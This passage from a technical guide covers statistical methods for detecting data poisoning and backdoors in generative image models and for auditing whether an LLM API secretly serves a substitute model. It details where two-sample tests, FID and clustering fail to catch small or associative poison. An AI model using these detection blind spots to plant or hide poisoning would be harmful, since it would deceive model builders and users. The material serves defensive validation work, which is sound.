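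The result also depends on the kernel. A very wide Gaussian kernel responds mainly to differences in averages, while a very narrow one makes almost every pair of images look unrelated. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the MMD test is optimal for differences measured by MMD itself but, with a fixed kernel, not for other natural classes of difference.

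### The classifier two-sample test

A builder can also train a neural network to distinguish the two sets. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the reference samples 0 and the generated samples 1, shuffle them together, and split them into a training part and a test part. They train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels and use its accuracy on the test part as the test statistic. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat chance, and the accuracy on n test samples approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

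If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + a, the power at a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt{n} - 1.645/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - a^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the eyepatches, the best possible classifier answers "generated" whenever it sees one and "reference" otherwise, and its accuracy is 50.5%. Reaching 80% power takes about 62,000 test samples, on top of the training samples. Most of the extra cost comes from images without eyepatches, on which the classifier is right about half the time and adds only noise. Using equal numbers from each side in the test part and a permutation threshold would remove most of this cost.

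The method can detect larger differences with few samples. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's network detected the difference 99.7% of the time with 201 test samples. The full MMD test detected it every time, but a faster approximation to MMD did so only 57.8% of the time.

The classifier is the weak point of this test. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) warns that a score near chance can mean either that the model is good or that the classifier failed to learn the difference. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) points out that a developer can get a misleadingly good score by undertraining the classifier. It also notes that the classifier sometimes separates the two sets easily even though the generated samples look good.

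A builder can check for a weak classifier by introducing a known difference and seeing whether the test detects it. In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) distort a known distribution by increasing amounts and record the smallest distortion that each test detects at false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, in up to 100 dimensions. To apply this to poisoning, a builder could mix known poison into a copy of the reference set and find the lowest share that the test detects.

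### Testing against a score

*A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) describes a test that compares one set of samples with a model's score, the gradient of its log-density, instead of with a second set of samples. Diffusion models learn scores, so a builder can test trusted photographs against the model without generating any images.

The test uses Stein's identity. If s is the score of a one-dimensional distribution g, then for any smooth function f that doesn't grow too fast,

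$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\left[s(x)\,f(x) + f'(x)\right] = 0$$

For N(0,1), the score is −x. With f(x) = x, the average becomes 1 − E[x²], which is zero when the variance is 1. Samples with mean 0 and variance 4 would give −3, which reveals the mismatch. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) finds the largest violation over a whole family of functions, which the kernel defines:

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x)\!\cdot\! s(x')\,k + s(x)\!\cdot\!\nabla_{x'}k + s(x')\!\cdot\!\nabla_{x}k + \nabla_{x}\!\cdot\!\nabla_{x'}k\right]$$

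Here x and x′ are trusted samples, k is short for k(x, x′), and s is the model's score. A diffusion model learns the score of noisy images, so the trusted samples need the same level of noise. The learned score is also only an estimate, and its errors can cause a rejection.

The KSD test can miss even heavy poisoning. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Liu, 2023) shows that the test can have little power when two distributions have the same well-separated modes in different proportions. As the modes move apart, the power falls to the false-alarm rate. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the poison share hardly affects the noiseless score near the clean data, so the test would pass the model at either 5% or 50% poison.

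Liu's remedy is to perturb the samples before testing them. With a diffusion model, testing at intermediate noise levels should also help, because the score there does depend on the poison share. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) found that the choice of kernel matters too, since one of two kernels detected the wrong proportions more reliably on mixtures of this kind.

### Why no test finds every difference

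*AgentProv* (2026), which uses MMD to check how a model chooses between tools, points out that a suitable kernel can detect any difference between distributions over a finite set of outcomes, given enough samples. The trouble is how many samples that can take. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that telling two identical distributions on k outcomes from two that are at least Δ apart takes, up to a constant factor,

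$$\max\left(\frac{k^{2/3}}{\Delta^{4/3}},\ \frac{k^{1/2}}{\Delta^{2}}\right)$$

samples. Δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Their own test achieves this rate, and no test can guarantee a better one, even if it only has to be right two times in three. The table applies the formula to images with yes-or-no attributes, with Δ = 0.1, the most that 5% poison can cause.

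| Attributes | Possible combinations | Samples required, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 1 million | 220,000 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.3 billion |

With too few samples, hardly any combination of attributes appears twice, leaving almost nothing to compare. No generative model matches its data exactly, so a builder would prefer a tolerant test, which accepts small differences and rejects large ones. Such a test needs even more samples, and Chan and colleagues cite a result that puts the number at about k/log k for a fixed Δ, or roughly 40 billion for 40 attributes.

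Tests on continuous data also lose power in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the power of kernel and distance-based tests falls polynomially as the dimension grows, if the alternatives are chosen so that comparisons across dimensions are fair. For example, suppose images consist of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, and an attacker shifts the average of one of them by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test of that value alone needs about 1,600 samples from each set, while a test that adds up the squared differences in all 3,072 averages needs about 39,000.

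These lower bounds concern the worst case, in which the builder doesn't know where to look. Comparing only chosen features makes the problem manageable, but the test then misses any change that doesn't affect them. For example, comparing the frequencies of single attributes can't reveal associative poisoning, however many samples the builder collects. Features from an image-recognition network that ignores faint patterns would be poorly suited to finding a faint stamp.

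### Validation in particle physics

Physicists increasingly use generative models to replace slow simulations of particle collisions, and they need to know how accurate these models are. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, tested FlowSim, a model that generates jets (sprays of particles from proton collisions), each described by 16 numbers. Their classifier estimates f(x), the logarithm of how much more common a jet like x is in the generated data than in the reference data. The test statistic is

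$$t = 2\left[\sum_{\text{generated}} f(x) - \frac{N_D}{N_R}\sum_{\text{reference}}\left(e^{f(x)} - 1\right)\right]$$

where N_D and N_R are the numbers of generated and reference jets. Unlike accuracy, this statistic gives a jet more influence when the classifier finds it much more typical of one side. The researchers compared FlowSim's output with a million jets from the conventional simulator. To find out how large t gets by chance, they compared 200 sets of simulator jets with other simulator jets.

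| Jets tested | Median Z-score | Corresponding p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 1.62 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 3.82 | 0.007% |
| 200,000 | 11.82 | below 10⁻³¹ |

The Z-score expresses a p-value as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Two hundred comparisons can't measure a p-value below about 0.5%, so the researchers estimated smaller ones from a curve fitted to the 200 results. They say the fitted curve matches the results well, but they don't fully understand why.

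The same model passes easily with 5,000 jets and fails overwhelmingly with 200,000, so a pass means little unless the builder also reports the sample size and the test's power. Liu and Briol (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that a large enough sample always leads to rejection, because no model is exactly right. They recommend testing whether the data could have come from a mild perturbation of the model, and show that existing kernel goodness-of-fit tests aren't robust to such perturbations. Cappelli and colleagues use the growth of the Z-score with sample size to estimate how many jets physicists can generate before the model's flaws become detectable. For FlowSim, the Z-score stays below 1 up to about 10,000 jets and below 3 up to about 40,000.

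They also reversed the roles and tested real samples against a large generated set, which gave lower Z-scores. With a model of a four-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, for instance, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.02. They suggest this is because generative models put some probability where the real data have almost none, which is easier to see in the generated samples. By the same reasoning, testing generated samples against real ones should work better than the reverse when poison adds something that the clean data lack.

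### Checking which model an API serves

Companies sell access to language models through APIs, which return text but hide the model. A provider could save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. If it does this for a share ρ of requests, the output follows the contamination formula with ρ in place of ε, so auditing the API is much the same statistical problem as testing for poison.

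Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed or watermarked. They then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them differed from the published models. A kernel that checks only whether two answers are identical can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical answers. The token-matching kernel can't detect every difference, and it did worst on a mild form of compression, but it had the highest power with few samples.

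Partial substitution was much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. At 20% substitution, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. The formula for mixtures explains this drop, because MMD² at 20% substitution is only 4% of its value at full substitution. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in the software that runs a model can cause false alarms.

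*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with both problems. Honest providers choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default instructions, so the null hypothesis must cover many legitimate distributions. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each of the provider's answers is under it. The auditor then makes a single adjustment to the sampling temperature, which removes any shift that affects all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor repeats the procedure for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these counts.

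With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With thresholds set the same way, an MMD test and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected this substitution in the settings tried. The method failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served by its developer.

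Counting odd answers works because each substituted answer tends to look odd on its own. A similar count could find stamped images but not associative poisoning, in which every image looks ordinary. The method also requires the weights of the genuine model, and a builder who suspects poisoning usually has no clean model to compare with.

### When the reference set contains the poison

All of these tests assume a trustworthy reference set. Suppose the model's output has a contamination share ε and the reference set has a share ε_R of the same poison. The difference between the two distributions is

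$$(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_R)\,(q - p)$$

If the reference set comes from the same pool as the training data, it has the same eyepatch rate, and the null hypothesis is true for a model that copied its data well. The poisoned model then passes 95% of the time, whatever the sample size. Partial contamination of the reference set makes the test less sensitive. If the reference set's eyepatch rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, distinguishing it from the model's 2% takes about 10,800 samples from each side instead of 2,300.

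Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, offer a version of the MMD test that tolerates some corruption. The user specifies r, the largest number of samples in the two sets that an attacker might have replaced. The test then adds a safety margin to the permutation threshold for MMD (the square root of the quantity in the formula above):

$$\frac{2r\sqrt{2K}}{n}$$

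Here n is the size of the smaller set and K is the kernel's largest value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. For 1,000 samples and r = 10, the margin is 0.028. With this margin, corrupted samples can't push the false-alarm rate above the chosen level. Schrab and Kim prove that the test achieves the best possible rate, and still does when it tolerates up to about √n corrupted samples.

But a test that tolerates corruption in the reference set will also miss some poison in the output. Poison with contamination share ε can raise the MMD by at most ε√(2K). Even with unlimited samples, the test can't detect poison unless ε is more than twice r/n. For example, a builder who allows for 1% corruption in the reference set can't expect to detect less than 2% poison. If the attacker could have replaced the whole reference set, no test can work.

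Particle physicists largely avoid this problem because they have a trusted simulator that can produce new reference data. A builder of image models has to commission photographs or use an archive from before the attack. But an archive from 2015 differs from a 2026 collection in cameras, clothes and hairstyles, and a sensitive test will reject a clean model for that reason alone. Testing against several small reference sets from unrelated sources can help, because a planted change should show up against all of them, unlike the peculiarities of any one source.

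### What a rejection shows

A rejection is evidence that the learned distribution differs from the distribution behind the reference set. It doesn't show that the model was poisoned, because guidance, mode dropping, a fast sampler or chance variation between training runs can each change the output of a clean model.

API auditors allow for harmless variation by widening the null hypothesis, and a builder could do the same. The builder would train several models on trusted data, measure how far each one's output is from the reference set, and treat the suspect model as abnormal only if its output is further away than all of theirs. Training the extra models is expensive, and the wider null hypothesis makes small shifts harder to detect.

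The base-rate problem applies to models as well as to images. If 1% of published models are poisoned and a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, only 14% of the models it rejects will be poisoned.

Passing the test does not prove that a model is safe. The change in its distribution may be too small to detect at the sample size used, the features being compared may not capture it, or the model may have a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in ordinary sampling.

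To find the cause of a rejection, the builder can retrain the model without a suspect data source and repeat the test. If the difference disappears in several retrained models, the data from that source probably caused it. Determining whether someone planted the data requires other evidence, such as who supplied the files and when they changed.

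## Quality scores, what they miss, and how to locate the error

Most papers on image generators report a single FID score instead of the result of a two-sample test. The score comes with no false-alarm rate, so a builder has to know how much it varies between clean models before interpreting a change. Even then, a single score can't show where two distributions differ.

### What FID compares

Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, turns each image into 2,048 features. FID uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features in the reference set (r) and the generated set (g):

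$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\sqrt{\Sigma_r \Sigma_g}\right)$$

Tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the square root is the matrix that gives Σ_rΣ_g when multiplied by itself. The result is the squared W₂ distance between two Gaussians with these means and covariances, so it depends on no other property of the features.

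In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the clean data follow N(0,1) and 2% of a model's outputs come from N(5,1) instead. The outputs then have mean 0.1 and variance 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 1.49, so the distance is 0.01 + 0.049, or about 0.06. A model that shifted every output by 0.24 would get the same score. The distance grows roughly with the square of the poisoned share, so at 1% poison it is 0.016.

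Two different distributions can also have a distance of zero. A model that outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as N(0,1).

More worryingly, poison can improve FID by offsetting a common fault, the loss of variety caused by guidance. Suppose guidance has narrowed an unpoisoned model's output to N(−0.10, 0.48), which is a distance of about 0.105 from the clean data. If 2% of the output now comes from N(5,1), the mean returns to 0, the variance returns to 1, and the distance falls to zero. This might explain why some of Pan and colleagues' poisoned models scored better than clean ones, though nobody has tested it.

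### What the other scores add

Kernel inception distance (KID) is the squared MMD between the two sets of features, usually with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. With this kernel, KID in one dimension equals 3Δ₁² + 3Δ₂² + Δ₃², where Δⱼ is the difference between the two sets' averages of xʲ. The poisoned model with an FID of zero has a Δ₃ of 2.66, so its KID is about 7. The model that outputs only −1 and 1 has an FID and a KID of zero.

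KID is also better suited to a small trusted set, because its usual estimate is correct on average at any sample size. FID is biased for finite samples, and *HistoFID* (2026), which evaluates generated tissue images, notes that the bias depends on the model. Two models can therefore swap ranks for reasons unrelated to image quality. The problem is severe with 1,000 trusted images, because their features can vary along at most 999 independent directions in a 2,048-dimensional space.

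Four other scores use neighbourhoods. An image's neighbourhood is the region of feature space that is no farther from the image than its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | Share of generated images that fall in some reference image's neighbourhood |
| Recall | Share of reference images that fall in some generated image's neighbourhood |
| Density | Average number of reference neighbourhoods that contain a generated image, divided by k |
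| Coverage | Share of reference images whose neighbourhood contains a generated image |

Precision falls when a model generates images unlike the real data, and recall and coverage fall when it stops generating some kinds of real image. Obvious poison in 2% of the output lowers precision by about two percentage points. But if the reference set contains even one such image, that image's nearest neighbours are far away, so its neighbourhood is very large and much of the poison in the output counts as genuine. Density reduces this problem because a single neighbourhood adds only 1/k to a sample's count.

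None of the four scores is good at detecting when a model produces too many images of a genuine type. With k = 5 and two large sets of equal size, coverage should be about 97% for a type of image that the model produces at the right rate. It drops to 87% if the model produces that type half as often as it should, but rises only to 99.6% if it produces it twice as often. An attack that makes common combinations more common could leave all four scores nearly unchanged.

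### Inception features and human judgement

The choice of features can matter more than the formula that compares them. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to judge whether single images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers about 41 models trained on four datasets. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and tied with GANs on the fourth, a set of faces, yet FID often ranked GANs higher.

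The researchers attributed much of the mismatch between scores and human judgement to Inception. In images of faces, the regions that most affected its features were usually outside the face. On datasets other than CIFAR10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with human judgement. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large set of unlabelled images, largely fixed the mismatch. CLIP's features concentrated on the main objects in a picture, while DINOv2's also reflected the picture's overall structure. When computed from the same network's features, the Fréchet distance (the FID formula applied to any features) and the kernel distance ranked the models almost identically.

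This is good evidence for using DINOv2 to rank image quality, but weak evidence that it helps to find poison. People who look at one image at a time can't tell whether a model produces too many images of that kind. Associative poisoning uses genuine photographs, so a model that learned the poisoned data perfectly would produce realistic images.

### What recent work recommends

Evaluators have partly followed this advice while keeping FID for comparison with older results. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) bases nearly all its feature-based scores, including KID, on DINOv2. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, uses the DINOv2 version that Stein and colleagues recommended. It compares eight versions and finds that they rank five models in mostly the same order but give scores on different scales, so scores from different versions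 aren't directly comparable. *HistoFID* matches sample sizes and reports precision and recall alongside the distance.

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies by chance. They trained the same diffusion-type model 25 times on ImageNet with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between copies, or about 1.3% of the average score, and 0.14 between image sets from the same copy. Larger models and longer training hardly reduced the relative spread.

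They recommend tuning guidance for each copy, reporting an error bar over several training runs, and treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is low, because if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3%, two clean models will differ by more than that about half the time. A builder who wants a 5% false-alarm rate needs a threshold of about 3.5%.

Some developers now train directly on the Fréchet distance. *AdvFD* (2026) does this for diffusion models and cites another method from the same year. For such models, a low distance computed on the same features is no longer an independent check.

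### When an unchanged score is informative

The published FID scores of poisoned models provide little evidence about whether FID can detect poison. Pan and colleagues measured FID on prompts other than the one they attacked, so their scores can show only that the damage didn't spread to those prompts. Mohus and colleagues compared each generator's output with its own training set, which for the poisoned models included the poison. The clean and poisoned models had similar scores, which shows that they learned their respective training data about equally well.

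FID measured against clean photographs could in principle respond to associative poisoning, because the covariance matrix records how features vary together. The correlation between being male and having high cheekbones was −0.24 in the clean photographs, −0.135 in the clean GANs' output and 0.440 in the poisoned GANs' output. If the feature space had only those two dimensions, each with variance 1, the distance from the clean photographs would be 0.006 for the clean GANs and 0.24 for the poisoned ones. Real Inception features may barely reflect cheekbones, and the other 2,000 or so dimensions could hide the difference. A three-way pattern that leaves every pair of features independent wouldn't change their covariance.

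An unchanged score is evidence against poisoning only if the reference set is clean, the sample includes images generated from the affected prompts, the features respond to the planted change, and the change is large compared with the variation between training runs. A builder can check the last two conditions by mixing known poisoned images into a clean model's output and recording the share of poisoned images at which the score leaves its normal range.

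### Splitting the distance by direction

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show how to find which features cause a high score. Let T be the map that turns the reference Gaussian into the generated one with the least average squared movement. The contribution of a direction w, a vector of length 1, is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w\cdot(x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

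where x follows the reference Gaussian. For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the contributions add up to the whole distance.

In a comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, one direction in feature space accounted for 24% of the FID. Of 24 concepts, each represented by photographs selected with CLIP, simplicity of composition matched this direction best. Pictures of single objects were more common in the model's output than in COCO. Increasing the number of sampling steps from 15 to 50 improved an automatic estimate of how much people would like the images, but it also raised the FID, which is worse. Two thirds of the rise in FID came from the same direction.

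A worse score can therefore reflect a harmless difference in composition. If poison shifts the average features, the direction of that shift might stand out in the same way, but Lee and Kim didn't test a poisoned model. A fixed list of concepts may also lack the right name. They couldn't identify the third-largest direction with their list, but found that it involved food when they used ImageNet class names instead. If the total distance is zero, each direction's contribution is zero too.

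### Auditing attributes

A builder who knows which attribute to check can count it with a classifier and correct the reported frequency p̂. With α₁ and α₀ again the classifier's accuracy on images with and without the attribute, the corrected estimate is

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}$$

People labelled 64.2% of one face GAN's images as women. A classifier with α₁ = 0.947 and α₀ = 0.983 labelled 61.0% as women, which the correction raises to 0.593/0.930 = 63.8%. Teo and colleagues also correct the ends of the 95% confidence interval, which moves it from 60.2–61.8% to 62.9–64.6%, so it now contains the true value.

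Rare attributes need the correction most. If a classifier is right 99% of the time on images with and without an attribute, and the attribute's true frequency doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured frequency rises by only about half, from 1.98% to 2.96%. The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on generated images as on the images used to measure them. Teo and colleagues found this to be a good approximation for ordinary faces, but a planted pattern could change the error rates.

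The wording of prompts also has to be the same for both models. In hand-labelled images from Stable Diffusion, women made up 23% of the faces for a prompt ending in "one person" and 55% for the same prompt ending in "a person". An auditor who worded the prompts differently for two models could mistake the effect of the wording for poisoning.

### Comparing subgroups and prompts

A program can search for the affected subgroup if each image has several labels. *Domain-agnostic and Multi-level Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) pools generated and training images and looks for subgroups in which the odds that an image is generated differ from those in the whole pool. With 10,000 images from each source, the expected odds are 1 to 1. A subgroup with 300 generated images and 100 training images has odds of 3 to 1. To look for poison, a builder should compare the generated images with trusted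 images instead of the training images. Some subgroups will look extreme by chance, so the search needs a threshold set by a permutation test.

Text-to-image models should be compared on images paired with their prompts. Swapping the captions of cats and dogs leaves the overall mix of images unchanged, so any score computed without the prompts stays the same. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) multiplies the similarity of two prompts by the similarity of their images. A dog generated for "cat" then has low similarity to both the reference's cats, because the images differ, and its dogs, because the prompts differ. The method finds groups of prompt-image pairs that are more common in one model's output than in the other's.

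The method was first tested on two image sets made to disagree on ten of 20 prompts for grey or coloured digits, with 1,000 images per prompt. The top ten groups matched those ten prompts. A second test compared two real models, SDXL and PixArt-Σ, on nine occupations. The models differed most on nurses and only slightly on judges. Neither model was a trusted reference, so this comparison can't show which one is wrong.

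Other tools describe differences in words. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) presents a search that found PixArt adding wet streets to images when the prompt was about loneliness. *CCDiff* describes the differences between two image sets using a pool of candidate concepts. These tools can suggest an attribute that nobody thought to count, and the builder can then measure it on new images.

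### Differential clustering

Differential clustering looks for types of image that a model produces more often than a reference, without labels or prompts. The method of Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, is called FINC and works as follows:

1. Turn each image into features x, for example with DINOv2, and choose the width σ of a Gaussian kernel.
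2. Draw r random vectors ω from a Gaussian with variance 1/σ² in each direction. Turn each image into a list φ(x) of the values cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x), all divided by √r. The dot product of two lists approximates the kernel similarity of the two images.
3. Average the matrix φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over each set to get C_model and C_ref, and compute C_model − ρC_ref. The number ρ, at least 1, sets how many times more common a type has to be.
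4. Find the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Each one should correspond to an over-produced type.
5. Score every image by its dot product with an eigenvector u, that is, u·φ(x), and look at the images with the highest scores.

If images of the same type have a similarity near 1 and images of different types a similarity near 0, a type that makes up a fraction a of the model's output and b of the reference has an eigenvalue of about a − ρb. For example, if stamped trucks are 4% of the output and 1% of the reference, their eigenvalue is about 0.02 at ρ = 2. At ρ = 5 it is negative, so the method doesn't report them.

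Zhang and colleagues tested FINC on handwritten digits. They split the digits into a reference half and a test half, then coloured half of the test images, using a different colour for each digit. The ten strongest groups FINC found were the ten kinds of coloured digit. On ImageNet, FINC found types of image that various generators over-produced, such as koalas for one diffusion model. With 2,000 random vectors and 250,000 images in each set, FINC took 74 seconds on a GPU. The three older approaches they tried ran out of GPU memory above 10,000 images.

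Finding the coloured digits was much easier than finding most poison, because each digit made up about 5% of the test images and never appeared in the reference. Full-strength associative poisoning of CelebA makes men with high cheekbones 3.2 times as common in the training data. If a model reproduces that increase and the features separate these men from other faces, the increase should be detectable at ρ = 2. If the attacker controls 10% of the data, these men become only 1.2 times as common, and finding them requires a ρ close to 1, at which many harmless differences would also appear.

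### A working order for validation

These methods work best in an order that narrows the search at each step.

1. Choose trusted data. Collect images by a route the attacker couldn't reach, and match their sizes and compression to the generated ones, because resizing and JPEG compression alone can change FID. Keep half for the final counts, since a search through many groups will always find something odd in the images it searched. This step establishes nothing about the model but limits what the others can find. A type that occurs once in 1,000 images will appear about once in a trusted set of 1,000.

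2. Test the whole output. Run a two-sample test, and compare the model's Fréchet distance with those of several clean models. A clear difference establishes that the output is abnormal, but not why, and a pass doesn't rule out a small change or a backdoor.

3. Test by prompt and subgroup, even after a pass. If a stamp appears in 73% of the images for one class out of ten, it appears in only 7% of the output when the builder requests all classes equally often. This step establishes which requests or groups the problem affects.

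4. Locate the excess. Run differential clustering on the affected group, look at the images with the highest scores, and name what they share. Then count that feature in new generated images and in the unused trusted ones, correcting for classifier errors. The counts establish what is wrong and by how much.

5. Trace it to training samples. FINC's score works on any image, so the builder can use the same eigenvector to rank the training set. Comparing the feature's frequency under the affected captions with its frequency in the output helps to separate bad data from bad training. If the training images show a similar excess, the model probably learned it from them, and the builder can check where they came from. Retraining without them can confirm this. If the training images show no excess, the cause is more likely to be the training procedure, the sampler or tampered weights, and cleaning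 the dataset won't fix it.
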